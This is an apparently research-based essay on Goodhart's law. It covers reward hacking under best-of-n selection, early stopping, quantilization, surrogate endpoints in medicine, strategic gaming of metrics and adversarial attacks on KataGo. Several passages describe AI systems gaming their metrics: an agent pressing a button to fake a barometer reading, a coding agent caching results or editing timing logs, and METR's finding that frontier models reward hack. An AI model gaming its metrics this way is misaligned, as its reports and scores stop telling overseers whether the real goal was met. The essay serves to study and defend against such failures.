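An average can hide a decline in individual cases. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each step, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A verifier simulated each one and scored its safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The researchers put errors into the verifier, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimeters or making the arm respond too strongly.

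Across 60 simulated task cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of runs completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. An accurate verifier reached 49.8 percent. A designer who saw only these averages would choose 75 candidates, but some tasks went worse with more candidates. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, success fell from five runs in ten with 5 candidates to one in ten with 75. When it had to place a banana, the runs that broke a safety rule rose from four in ten with 5 candidates to eight in ten with 50. Each of these results comes from only ten runs, and the researchers picked these tasks because they showed the effect.

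Their count of individual decisions is stronger evidence. They took saved decisions in which the verifier misplaced objects, and chose among only the movements it judged safe. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. No filter that uses the same predictions can remove these errors.

### Stopping early and penalizing distance

Early stopping requires measuring the true goal on only one set of sampled outputs. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each output by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of outputs with a lower proxy score, so a designer can reweight those measurements to estimate the average goal for any n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a program called HedgeTune that uses this method to find the n at which the estimated goal stops rising.

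The sample has to include enough high scorers. With n = 100, about 95 percent of the weight falls on the top 3 percent of outputs, and a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 of these. Measuring more outputs near the top, and weighting them accordingly, makes the estimate much more precise.

The average value of a bounded goal can change direction more than once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it changes direction at most once, which would simplify the search for the peak, but the theorem is too strong. Suppose the goal is worth 1 for outputs in the bottom half by metric and for those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.60 with one candidate, 0.39 with three, 0.95 with 50 and 0.37 with 1,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if the goal itself changes direction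 at most once as the percentile rises. Otherwise a designer should calculate the average over the whole range of n before choosing.

In the earlier model of the coding agent, the best of 200 changes to the test suite saved about 22.4 seconds on average. Suppose that one change in 500 instead stores old results, so it has the highest measured saving but saves no real time.

| Changes compared | Chance that at least one stores old results | Average real saving (seconds) |
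|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 14.7 |
| 75 | 14% | 16.9 |
| 200 | 33% | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 3.6 |

The best cap is about 75 changes, well below the 200 in the task statement. But if the designer times the leading changes after a real edit and discards the false ones, the full 200 will again save about 22.4 seconds. Inspection is therefore better when it can detect the flaws, and stopping early is for when nobody knows how to detect them.

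Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty during training made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at a given KL distance, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues tested an idealized version of the penalty and found that its peak scores grew with data in the same way as best-of-n's.

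The penalty's weakness is that it measures how far a system moves but not in which direction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model can adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence, and that severe overoptimization occurs even under strict limits. This agrees with the proof by Kwa and colleagues that a penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A penalty is convenient in training, but setting its strength still requires measuring the goal.

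### Choosing at random among the better options

Quantilization means choosing at random from the top fraction q of the outputs a system ordinarily produces, instead of choosing the single best one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, defines a quantilizer by a distribution of normal outputs, a fraction and a way of ranking outputs.

Choosing from the top 1 percent of outputs makes any output at most 100 times as likely as it ordinarily is, so a harmful output that the system ordinarily produces once in a million times will appear at most once in 10,000. In general, choosing from the top fraction q raises the expected harm by at most a factor of 1/q. The designer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful, only that harmful ones are rare among the system's ordinary outputs.

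Best-of-n has a similar guarantee with n in place of 1/q, so the two methods differ little when n is about 1/q. Quantilization has the advantage in large searches. In the docking example, one molecule in a million was an artifact, and a search of a billion filled the top 100 with artifacts. If the chemists chose at random from the top 1 in 10,000 instead, only about 1 percent of their picks would be artifacts, however large the library. They would give up some quality, because genuine molecules in that group average about 4.0, compared with 6.1 for the best in the billion.

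For the coding agent, choosing at random among the top five of 200 changes would save 17.4 seconds on average. That is slightly better than stopping early at 75 and clearly better than always taking the top change, but inspection does much better.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilization is inefficient for what it achieves, and that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful than the system it samples from. The guarantee supports the second objection, since a smaller q raises both the quality of the output and the possible harm. This is less of a problem for a narrow task in which ordinary outputs are harmless and the top few percent are good enough, but it is a serious problem if the task requires something the system almost never produces.

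Researchers have recently tested a similar method, soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). It favors high scorers but does not always take the highest, and a larger λ makes it favor them more strongly. In a test by Khalaf and colleagues, the metric was inaccurate only for the top 5 percent of answers. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved a true score 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n.

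The gains were smaller in the robot experiment. With 75 candidates, soft selection raised the share of safe completions from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the arm in the verifier responded too weakly, from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it responded too strongly, and only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent when objects were misplaced. These results come from the best or nearly the best of four settings, measured on the same runs the researchers used to compare the settings, so part of the gain is probably luck. A very soft rule lost most of the benefit of searching.

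### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar candidates

Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty from a candidate's score when the metric is likely to be unreliable for that candidate. The penalty is meant to make a real metric behave more like the ideal one, which would not score a candidate higher just because it is unfamiliar.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. They trained it only on grade-school math problems and tested it on grade-school math, harder math and a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates (n) and at 512 candidates.

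| Test | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, 512 | Reward with penalty, best n | Reward with penalty, 512 | Penalty alone, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder math | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On grade-school math, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak, which early stopping could not do. The last column shows that on the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model did better than combining the two, so the reward model made the results worse. In such a case the designer should replace the metric.

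Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value. They propose a different form of pessimism, which limits how strongly the selection can favor rare outputs, and prove that its performance does not fall as the number of candidates grows. The designer still has to choose the strength of the limit. Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike and so rejects some good ones.

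Designers can also combine several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why this reduces reward hacking. Combining models helps less when they share their errors, as language models used as judges often do.

### Collecting fresh data

All these methods work around the limits of the existing metric. A designer can also pause optimization, measure the goal on the system's latest outputs, retrain the metric and resume.

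Gao and colleagues worked out what this might achieve in reinforcement learning, where the gain in their experiment followed R = d(a − b log d). They assumed that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that distances add up. With k equal rounds, the gain becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Fresh data therefore add *b* × *d* × log *k*, which offsets part of the extremal loss but leaves the regressional shortfall in *a* unchanged. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds can reach four times the peak gain of one round. That can't continue for long, since improvements become harder to find. The researchers expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they did not test this.

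The survey by Wang and colleagues covers several training methods that update the metric together with the system. The main danger it describes is that the two adapt to each other and converge on the same shortcuts. In one of these methods, the model's own scores often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and the method still needed external human preferences. Fresh data should therefore include new measurements of the goal, especially for the highest-scoring outputs, because another model's scores for those outputs may only repeat the old error.

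### What a narrow task changes

The case for narrowness is mainly theoretical, because none of these experiments compares a narrow task with a broad one while holding the metric, the data and the search constant. The reasoning tests come closest, since the decline was worst on the varied tasks, but those tasks also differed in difficulty and in how well the reward model suited them.

Huang and colleagues show why the data need to cover the outputs that the optimizer can reach. Suppose the metric scores outputs from 0 to 1, and its average squared error on ordinary outputs is 0.01. It could be exactly right on 99 percent of those outputs and wrong by a full point on the other 1 percent. If the best outputs are in that 1 percent, the low average error is almost no evidence that the metric can find them. Huang and colleagues define coverage by how often the starting system produces the kinds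 of outputs that a much better system would choose. They prove that when such outputs are rare, no selection method can guarantee a good result from a metric with that average error.

Narrowing a task can improve coverage in two ways. An enforced restriction on inputs keeps out cases the metric has never been tested on, which removes some possible changes of regime. A narrow aim also makes old comparisons relevant to new prompts, which corresponds to a larger p in the formula by Aouad and colleagues. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 helps as much as collecting a hundred times as many comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, either change would raise the limit set by the data by about a third.

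Limiting the available actions has a more direct effect. If a mail sorter starts out equally likely to choose any of twelve bins, no selection rule can move its choice for one envelope by more than log 12, or about 2.5 nats. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the goal is still rising at that distance. This limit applies only to the choice of a bin. A team that compares thousands of versions of the sorter and keeps the one with the best test score can still overoptimize, because it is searching a much larger space.

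A narrow aim alone does little to shrink the search. The robot's tasks were as simple as moving one object to one place, and its verifier checked only five control steps ahead, but the arm could move in a vast number of ways and the verifier scored some of them too highly. Similarly, the coding agent may edit only configuration and setup files, but the possible edits are still practically unlimited, so its cap on the number of changes has to provide protection that its narrow aim doesn't.

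## Testing whether raising the metric raises the goal

A cap on the number of changes limits how far the coding agent can raise its metric, but it doesn't prevent the causal Goodhart effect, in which the agent raises the metric without advancing the goal. The best evidence about this effect comes from medicine, where researchers have run large experiments on metrics that doctors trusted.

### Selecting long answers and padding short ones

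Suppose the designer of a chatbot notices that longer answers tend to be better. The reason is that informativeness, X, drives both. An answer's length is X plus noise and its quality is X plus separate noise, where X and both noises are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. There are several ways to get an answer of length 2:

| How the answer reaches length 2 | Average informativeness | Average quality |
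|---|---|---|
| The system selects it from many ordinary answers | 1 | 1 |
| The system pads an average answer with filler | 0 | 0 |
| The system adds information until X is 2 | 2 | 2 |

Half of the variation in length comes from informativeness (X), so ordinary answers of length 2 have an average informativeness of 1 and an expected quality of 1. Padding changes neither X nor quality. The metric is the same in every row.

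The designer could not discover this problem by collecting more data on ordinary answers. Suppose instead that length did improve answers, and that quality equaled half the length plus normal noise with a variance of 1.5. Length and quality would have the same variances and the same correlation of 0.5 as before, but padding an answer would raise its quality. The designer can distinguish the two cases only by experimentally changing the length of some answers or by knowing how answers are produced.

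### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant classify causal failures by the variable that the optimizer changes.

An intervention may change a cause that the metric and the goal share. If the designer raises that cause, X, to 2 in every answer, average quality rises to 2. But length and quality then vary only through their separate noises, so picking the longest answer brings no further gain. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, pupils take two tests whose scores correlate, and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. Scores on both may rise, but each then predicts the other less well. Such an intervention can improve the goal once but leave the designer without a useful metric for further improvement.

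The optimizer may instead change an intermediate variable on the path from the goal to the metric. When a support chatbot solves a customer's problem, the customer has no reason to write again, so a company might count repeat messages and try to reduce them. Hiding the reply button also reduces them, but without solving the customers' problems.

Finally, the optimizer may set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades or a coding agent edits the log of running times.

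These failures can happen even when someone's beliefs were true before they acted. A developer may use an accurate map of wind speeds to choose the best sites for windmills, but building enough windmills slows the wind, and the map is no longer accurate.

### Do AI systems only select?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal effect. He argued that most AI does not act in the kind of environment where the effect would be a problem, and that where it does, the error is easy to avoid. In his example, an algorithm is chosen by its performance on test inputs. Only the other Goodhart effects can cause problems there, because the choice doesn't change how well any of the algorithms performs.

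Pure selection avoids the causal effect. A docking program, for example, ranks molecules whose properties don't depend on the ranking. But many systems that appear only to select also produce the candidates. A designer might measure the link between length and quality in answers written by people. If the chatbot often pads its drafts, the longest of 100 will often be padded. Each of the coding agent's 200 changes is an intervention on the test suite, and the agent selects only when it keeps the fastest. Selection is safe from the causal effect only if the designer measured the relation between metric and goal among candidates produced in the same way. Reinforcement learning is riskier still, because it changes how the model writes and can teach a model that never padded to start padding.

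Manheim was less hopeful than his co-author. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), he suggested that causal failures had been rare because people used their own understanding of cause and effect to choose which actions each system could take, and because test environments had simple structures. He expected the failures to appear when developers let systems act freely in complicated settings.

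A small experiment showed that even a very simple setting can produce a causal Goodhart failure. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ashton trained agents to play a dog that must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. High air pressure usually brings sunshine, and a barometer in the house is correct 90 percent of the time. The dog can leave with or without the coat, wait, or press a button that makes the barometer read high. Going without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain, while waiting or pressing the button loses 1.

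Leaving without a coat is worth 5.1 points on average after a genuine high reading, when the sun shines 82 percent of the time, but nothing after a press of the button, when it shines half the time. One standard learning method, DQN, still learned to press the button and go out without a coat in all ten training runs, and averaged 2.05 points. Another, A2C, learned to wait for a genuine high reading in all ten runs, and averaged 4.15.

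Ashton's hypothesis is that DQN can't tell genuine readings from forced ones because it learns from a store of past experiences that don't record whether the dog had just pressed the button. The rewards that follow genuine readings therefore make both kinds seem valuable. A2C, by contrast, learns only from the strategy it is currently following. Ashton notes that giving the agent a record of its previous actions might solve the problem. Still, the reward in this experiment was the true goal, so a designer who checked only the reward function would have found nothing wrong.

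Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025) that learning without regard to the causal structure behind the data can separate the metric from the goal. Their formalism covers ordinary confounding (the shared cause in the length example), a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. The result supports Manheim's concern in principle, but because it is theoretical, it can't establish how often deployed systems fail this way.

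### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Manheim's exemption of oracles (systems that only answer questions) from his warning is too generous if people act on the answers. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

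A hypothetical example shows why this might go unnoticed. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors and half have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy raises survival from 30 to 50 percent in the first group but has no effect on it in the second.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
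| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC improves because the hospital made the model's pessimistic predictions come true.

The metric can also fall while the goal improves. If the hospital had treated nobody before it had the model, then used the model to find and treat the fast-growing tumors, survival would rise from 50 to 60 percent while the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.60. A team that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would harm patients.

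Checking a model's calibration also can't show whether using the model helps patients. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the patients it gives a 70 percent chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A loss of calibration shows that something changed, but the change could be for better or worse.

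Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Within that case, their simulations found harmful models with improved accuracy at ordinary treatment effect sizes. The example also limits Garrabrant's point about choosing between algorithms. Picking the most accurate model is safe on a fixed set of test cases, but once doctors use the model, the choice affects patients, so a reviewer has to follow a system's output to the point where someone acts on it.

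### Two trials of trusted metrics

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, how they function or whether they survive. Trials that use one are usually shorter, smaller and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20 and 78 percent of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Some trials have assigned treatments at random and then measured both the surrogate and survival, so they provide unusually good evidence on what happens when people act on a metric.

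The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) studied heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats, a known risk factor for sudden death. Doctors were giving drugs that suppress these beats to hundreds of thousands of patients a year. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), each patient first tried the drugs, and only the 1,727 of 2,309 whose extra beats were suppressed were then randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. This made the test unusually favorable to the drugs, because they had already improved the metric in every patient compared.

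The investigators stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because the drugs were killing people. According to a summary of the final analysis in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 percent) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5 percent) on placebo. Extra beats did help identify patients at lower risk, since those whose beats were easy to suppress died of arrhythmia less often than those whose beats were hard to suppress. But reducing the beats with these drugs raised the risk.

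The evidence from diabetes is less dramatic and harder to interpret. People with type 2 diabetes who have more glycated hemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, have more heart disease. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to a target below 6.0 percent or a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9 percent. After a year, the median level was 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years, when 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22 percent higher in the intensive group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 46 percent, so the size of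 the harm is uncertain.

*Epidemiologic relationships between A1C and all-cause mortality* (2010) found that, within the same trial, patients with lower average blood sugar during treatment were still less likely to die. The intensive strategy appeared more dangerous than the standard one only for patients whose average stayed above 7 percent. The main problem may therefore have been something about the intensive treatment, or about the patients in whom it failed to work, rather than low blood sugar itself.

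How patients reach a low value also seems to matter. A table in *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients whose intensive group also reached 6.4 percent. Deaths in that group were 7 percent lower than in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Severe episodes of low blood sugar affected 2.7 percent of ADVANCE's intensive group and 16.2 percent of ACCORD's. However, the ADVANCE patients started at 7.2 percent rather than 8.1, so they needed a smaller reduction, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of how they achieved it.

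### What a valid surrogate must satisfy

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming's *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) gives two requirements for a surrogate outcome. The surrogate must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters to patients, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its net effect on that outcome. As a surrogate, extra heartbeats did not meet the second requirement.

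A simple linear model shows what the second requirement adds. Let a be the effect of an action on the metric, b the effect of the metric on the goal, and c the effect of the action on the goal by every other route. The total effect on the goal is

a × b + c.

Padding fails because b is zero. A heart drug might have a favorable a × b and still kill patients if c is harmful enough. Garrabrant's advice to check that the metric causes the goal is therefore sound but incomplete, because it covers b but not c.

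In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out as four criteria. The treatment must affect the goal, it must affect the metric, and the goal must depend on the metric. The fourth and most demanding criterion is that treated and untreated patients with the same metric value have the same distribution of outcomes. In the linear model, without hidden common causes, this means c is zero.

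An action can raise the average metric and lower the average goal even when it has no side effects. Suppose a tutoring program increases daily practice by ten minutes for 90 of 100 pupils and reduces it by ten minutes for the other 10. Ten extra minutes of practice raises test scores by 1 point for each of the 90, but by 20 points for each of the 10, who are struggling. The program raises average practice by eight minutes, and practice raises scores for everyone, but the average score falls by 1.1 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it as a case where a treatment raises the surrogate on average and the surrogate raises the outcome on average, but the treatment lowers the outcome.

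*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the metric must go with better outcomes. For every cutoff, treated cases must be at least as likely as untreated ones to score above it, so a higher average is not enough. And at any given value of the metric, treated cases must have outcomes at least as good as those of untreated cases. Checking the last condition requires measuring the goal in both groups, which a surrogate is meant to make unnecessary.

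Medical researchers collect many completed trials and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. If so, they rely on the surrogate for similar treatments. DeMets and colleagues describe such a check for checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. Individual patients whose tumors shrink live longer, but across 24 trials the correlation between a drug's effect on tumor shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57. In contrast, trials of drugs that lower blood pressure have validated it as a surrogate. DeMets and colleagues caution that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another, or even for another drug in the same class. Likewise, evidence that one way of raising an AI system's metric also raises the goal may not carry over to a new way of raising it.

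### Running the test on a narrow system

A designer can begin by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For the coding agent, one arrow goes from the running time on developers' own machines to how long they wait, and another from that wait to how soon they learn of a fault. The metric, which is the running time on the reference machine, has no arrow to any of these. It correlates with them because the same suite runs everywhere. The designer then lists the ways the agent can change the metric and follows the arrows from each to see whether it affects the goal.

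| Change | Effect on the metric | Effect on how soon developers learn of a fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests side by side | Improves | Sooner, if their machines can do it too | Allow, and test |
| Tune the setup to the reference machine | Improves | Little or none | Time the suite on several machines |
| Reuse stored results for an unchanged program | Improves | None | Time the suite after a real edit |
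| Skip slow tests | Improves | Later, for faults that only those tests catch | Block |

Such a list can include only the routes that someone has thought of. Two years after the CAST investigators stopped the two drugs, the reason for the extra deaths was still unknown. So the designer also needs a randomized trial, which means choosing at random who gets the system's changes and measuring the goal in both groups.

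The company could give the new suite to a random half of its developers and record how many minutes pass between the introduction of a fault and its discovery. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of δ minutes, each group needs roughly 16 × (σ/δ)² faults, where σ is the standard deviation of the discovery times. If σ is 20 minutes and the designer wants to detect a gain of 5, each group needs 256 faults, and more if many of them come from the same few people. Developers on a team often share a suite, so the company may have to randomize whole teams. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar trial for medical models, in which some caregivers are randomly chosen to have access to the model and others are not.

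The trial has to run for longer than the metric takes to respond. In ACCORD, the intensive group's blood sugar had stabilized after one year, but the investigators stopped the treatment only after patients had been in the trial for an average of three and a half years. Manyara and colleagues advise trial teams that rely on a surrogate to consider recording the real outcome too, because this can help validate the surrogate later. A designer could do this cheaply by continuing to measure the goal in a small random share of cases after launch.

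Manheim doubts that experiments can settle causal structure in complex systems, because changes can interact and a full test would have to cover every combination, which means 1,024 combinations for ten possible changes. This is a serious objection to learning the whole causal graph, but a designer who only wants to know whether an AI system helps can compare outcomes with and without it. The result holds for the changes the system made during the trial, so the designer needs a new trial if it starts making different ones.

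A programmer can also often restore a repository to its earlier state and run the same fault through both versions of the suite. Doctors cannot make the equivalent comparison, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* that, for this reason, even a randomized trial cannot show how a surrogate tracks the effect on individual patients. Their method therefore assumes the least favorable relation between the two that they consider plausible, and gives a surrogate a value near zero if it might mislead. Programmers face the same limit when they measure the suite's effect on people, who remember the first version.

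### When narrowness helps and when it hurts

Narrowing a task does not change whether its metric causes the goal. The treatment in CAST was very narrow, with one measurement, one kind of patient and a few drugs, but this did not make the measurement a cause of survival.

A narrow range of inputs doesn't change the causal arrows either, but it can make the metric worse for selection because of restriction of range. In the length example, cutting the variance of X to 0.25 lowers the correlation between length and quality from 0.5 to 0.2. This is not a causal failure, because nobody has intervened.

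Limiting a system's actions helps most against the causal effect. Without the button, Ashton's dog could not have changed the barometer reading, however badly it learned. The dog failed with only four possible actions, so the number of actions matters less than whether any of them changes the metric without changing the goal. A short list of actions also makes testing easier, since three possible changes have only eight combinations. A system that can only select among candidates is safe from the causal effect as long as the candidates arise in the same way as when the designer measured the relation between metric and goal, and nobody's later use of the system's choices changes the outcome.

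Narrowing can also do harm when it leads the designer to a metric further from the goal. Suppose that solving a customer's problem makes the customer satisfied, that satisfied customers don't write back, and that fewer repeat messages lower the count on a manager's screen. The count is the narrowest metric and the easiest to measure. If each of the three links has a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else connects the variables, the count has a correlation of 0.73 with solved problems, so selecting among ordinary chatbots by the count still captures 73 percent of the possible improvement under the normal model. But a chatbot can also interfere with any of the links. For example, hiding the reply button lowers the count without solving any problems. Asking a random sample of customers a week later whether their problem is gone takes more work, but hiding the button would not improve their answers.

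## Finding out who can gain by gaming the metric

A chatbot can end up hiding the reply button without anyone meaning to deceive the company. If the company then starts asking customers whether their problems are solved, that may fix the failure. An adversary is harder to deal with because it will look for another flaw after the designer fixes the first.

The adversarial effect requires someone who can influence the metric and would gain from a false score. The next step is therefore to list everyone who meets both conditions, including the people being scored, outside opponents and the system itself. For the coding agent that speeds up a test suite, the list might look like this:

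| Party | What it can influence | What it gains from a false score |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent | The setup files it edits | A higher score, which its training may have taught it to pursue |
| The team that runs the agent | The choice of reference machine, and which sessions to report | Credit for a large saving |
| Suppliers of testing plug-ins | Which plug-ins the company gets to consider | Sales |
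| Strangers who write outside packages | Some of the text and code the agent reads | Wider use of their package, or a way into the company's machines |

Anyone who meets only one condition can stay off the list, such as a rival company that might want the agent to fail but has no way to affect it.

### A supplier who falsifies nothing

Campbell's law is the observation that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant give this name to their model of an agent that benefits from a regulator's selection without faking anything. With R for the regulator and A for the agent, the two metrics in that model are

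M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X.

Suppose the company buys plug-ins that speed up its tests. A plug-in's real value to the company, G_R, is 2 or −2. The error, X, is a saving or loss that appears only on the reference machine, and it can be 3, 1, −1 or −3. Each sale brings the supplier a gain or loss, G_A, of 1 or −1. All sixteen combinations are equally common, and the company buys every plug-in with a score of at least 1.

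The supplier offers only the plug-ins for which G_A × X equals 3. These are the profitable ones that the reference machine overrates most and the unprofitable ones it overrates least.

| Plug-ins | Average value to the company | Average value to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| All that exist | 0 | 0 |
| Those the company would buy from the full range | 1 | 0 |
| All that the supplier offers | 0 | 0 |
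| Those the company buys from the supplier's offer | 0 | 1 |

The company buys every profitable plug-in and rejects every unprofitable one, because the unprofitable ones all score below 1. It also loses the benefit of its own selection. The supplier has kept only the plug-ins with the largest errors, so real differences now account for 31 percent of the variation in scores instead of 44 percent. A company that measured this share on plug-ins in general would miss the change, so it should measure the share on the plug-ins it is offered or choose the sample itself.

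### Paying for the metric

In that example, the company did nothing to change what the supplier wanted. A cobra effect starts when a designer rewards an agent for a high metric, which adds the metric to the agent's own goals. The name comes from what Manheim and Garrabrant call the "supposed" history of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, some people bred cobras to collect the bounty, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

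In their model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the designer ignored, perhaps because that cause had never varied. For example, nobody had bred cobras before the bounty, so the number of dead cobras had been a fair measure of hunting.

An agent can also exploit a reward just by selecting which results to report. A contractor paid for each second saved could time the suite 20 times and submit the best result. If the random error in each timing has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, this adds about 9 seconds to the claimed saving without any change to the suite.

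Reinforcement learning resembles a bounty, since it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever raised its score. A developer who trains a coding agent on test results may therefore create an adversary.

### When people know how they are scored

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored can respond to them. The designer announces a rule and people then decide whether to change their own features that it measures, so the designer should anticipate their response when choosing the rule.

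Suppose a hiring program gives applicants a score from 0 to 100 and passes everyone with at least c. Passing is worth B to an applicant, and each extra point costs k to fake. An applicant whose honest score is s will fake the difference if

k × (c − s) ≤ B.

So everyone within B/k points of the cutoff can gain by cheating. In the table, honest scores are spread evenly, an interview is worth ten hours of effort, and an hour of adding keywords to a résumé raises the score by one point.

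| Cutoff | Who knows the trick | Who passes | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Nobody | Honest scores from 70 up | 30% |
| 70 | Everyone | Honest scores from 60 up | 40% |
| 80 | Everyone | Honest scores from 70 up | 30% |
| 80 | Half of applicants | From 70 up if they know the trick, otherwise from 80 up | 25% |

If everyone can cheat equally well, raising the cutoff restores the original selection, but good applicants then have to waste up to ten hours each. If only some applicants know the trick, the higher cutoff rejects an honest applicant who scored 79 and accepts one who inflated a 71. The designer does better to raise k, for example by replacing the keyword count with a short supervised exercise. An applicant who spends the ten hours learning the job also raises the score, but this is welcome because it serves the goal.

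People do not always cheat when they can. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has people attempt many of the same software tasks as the models and pays them more for better scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports only one known case of a person exploiting the scoring as the models did, though on rare occasions people used an easier method, such as starting their clock late. An estimate based only on the hours that cheating takes may therefore overstate how much people will cheat, since honesty and reputation matter too.

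### Attacks on Go programs

Outside opponents may put far more effort into finding a flaw. The clearest experiments use Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Its rules are exact, and a computer can determine the winner without error.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, which had learned mostly by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position and use the answers to plan, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

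The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind. The adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. Against this version, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

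The researchers trained a second adversary against the version of KataGo protected by the passing rule, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against a version without the passing rule, it still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

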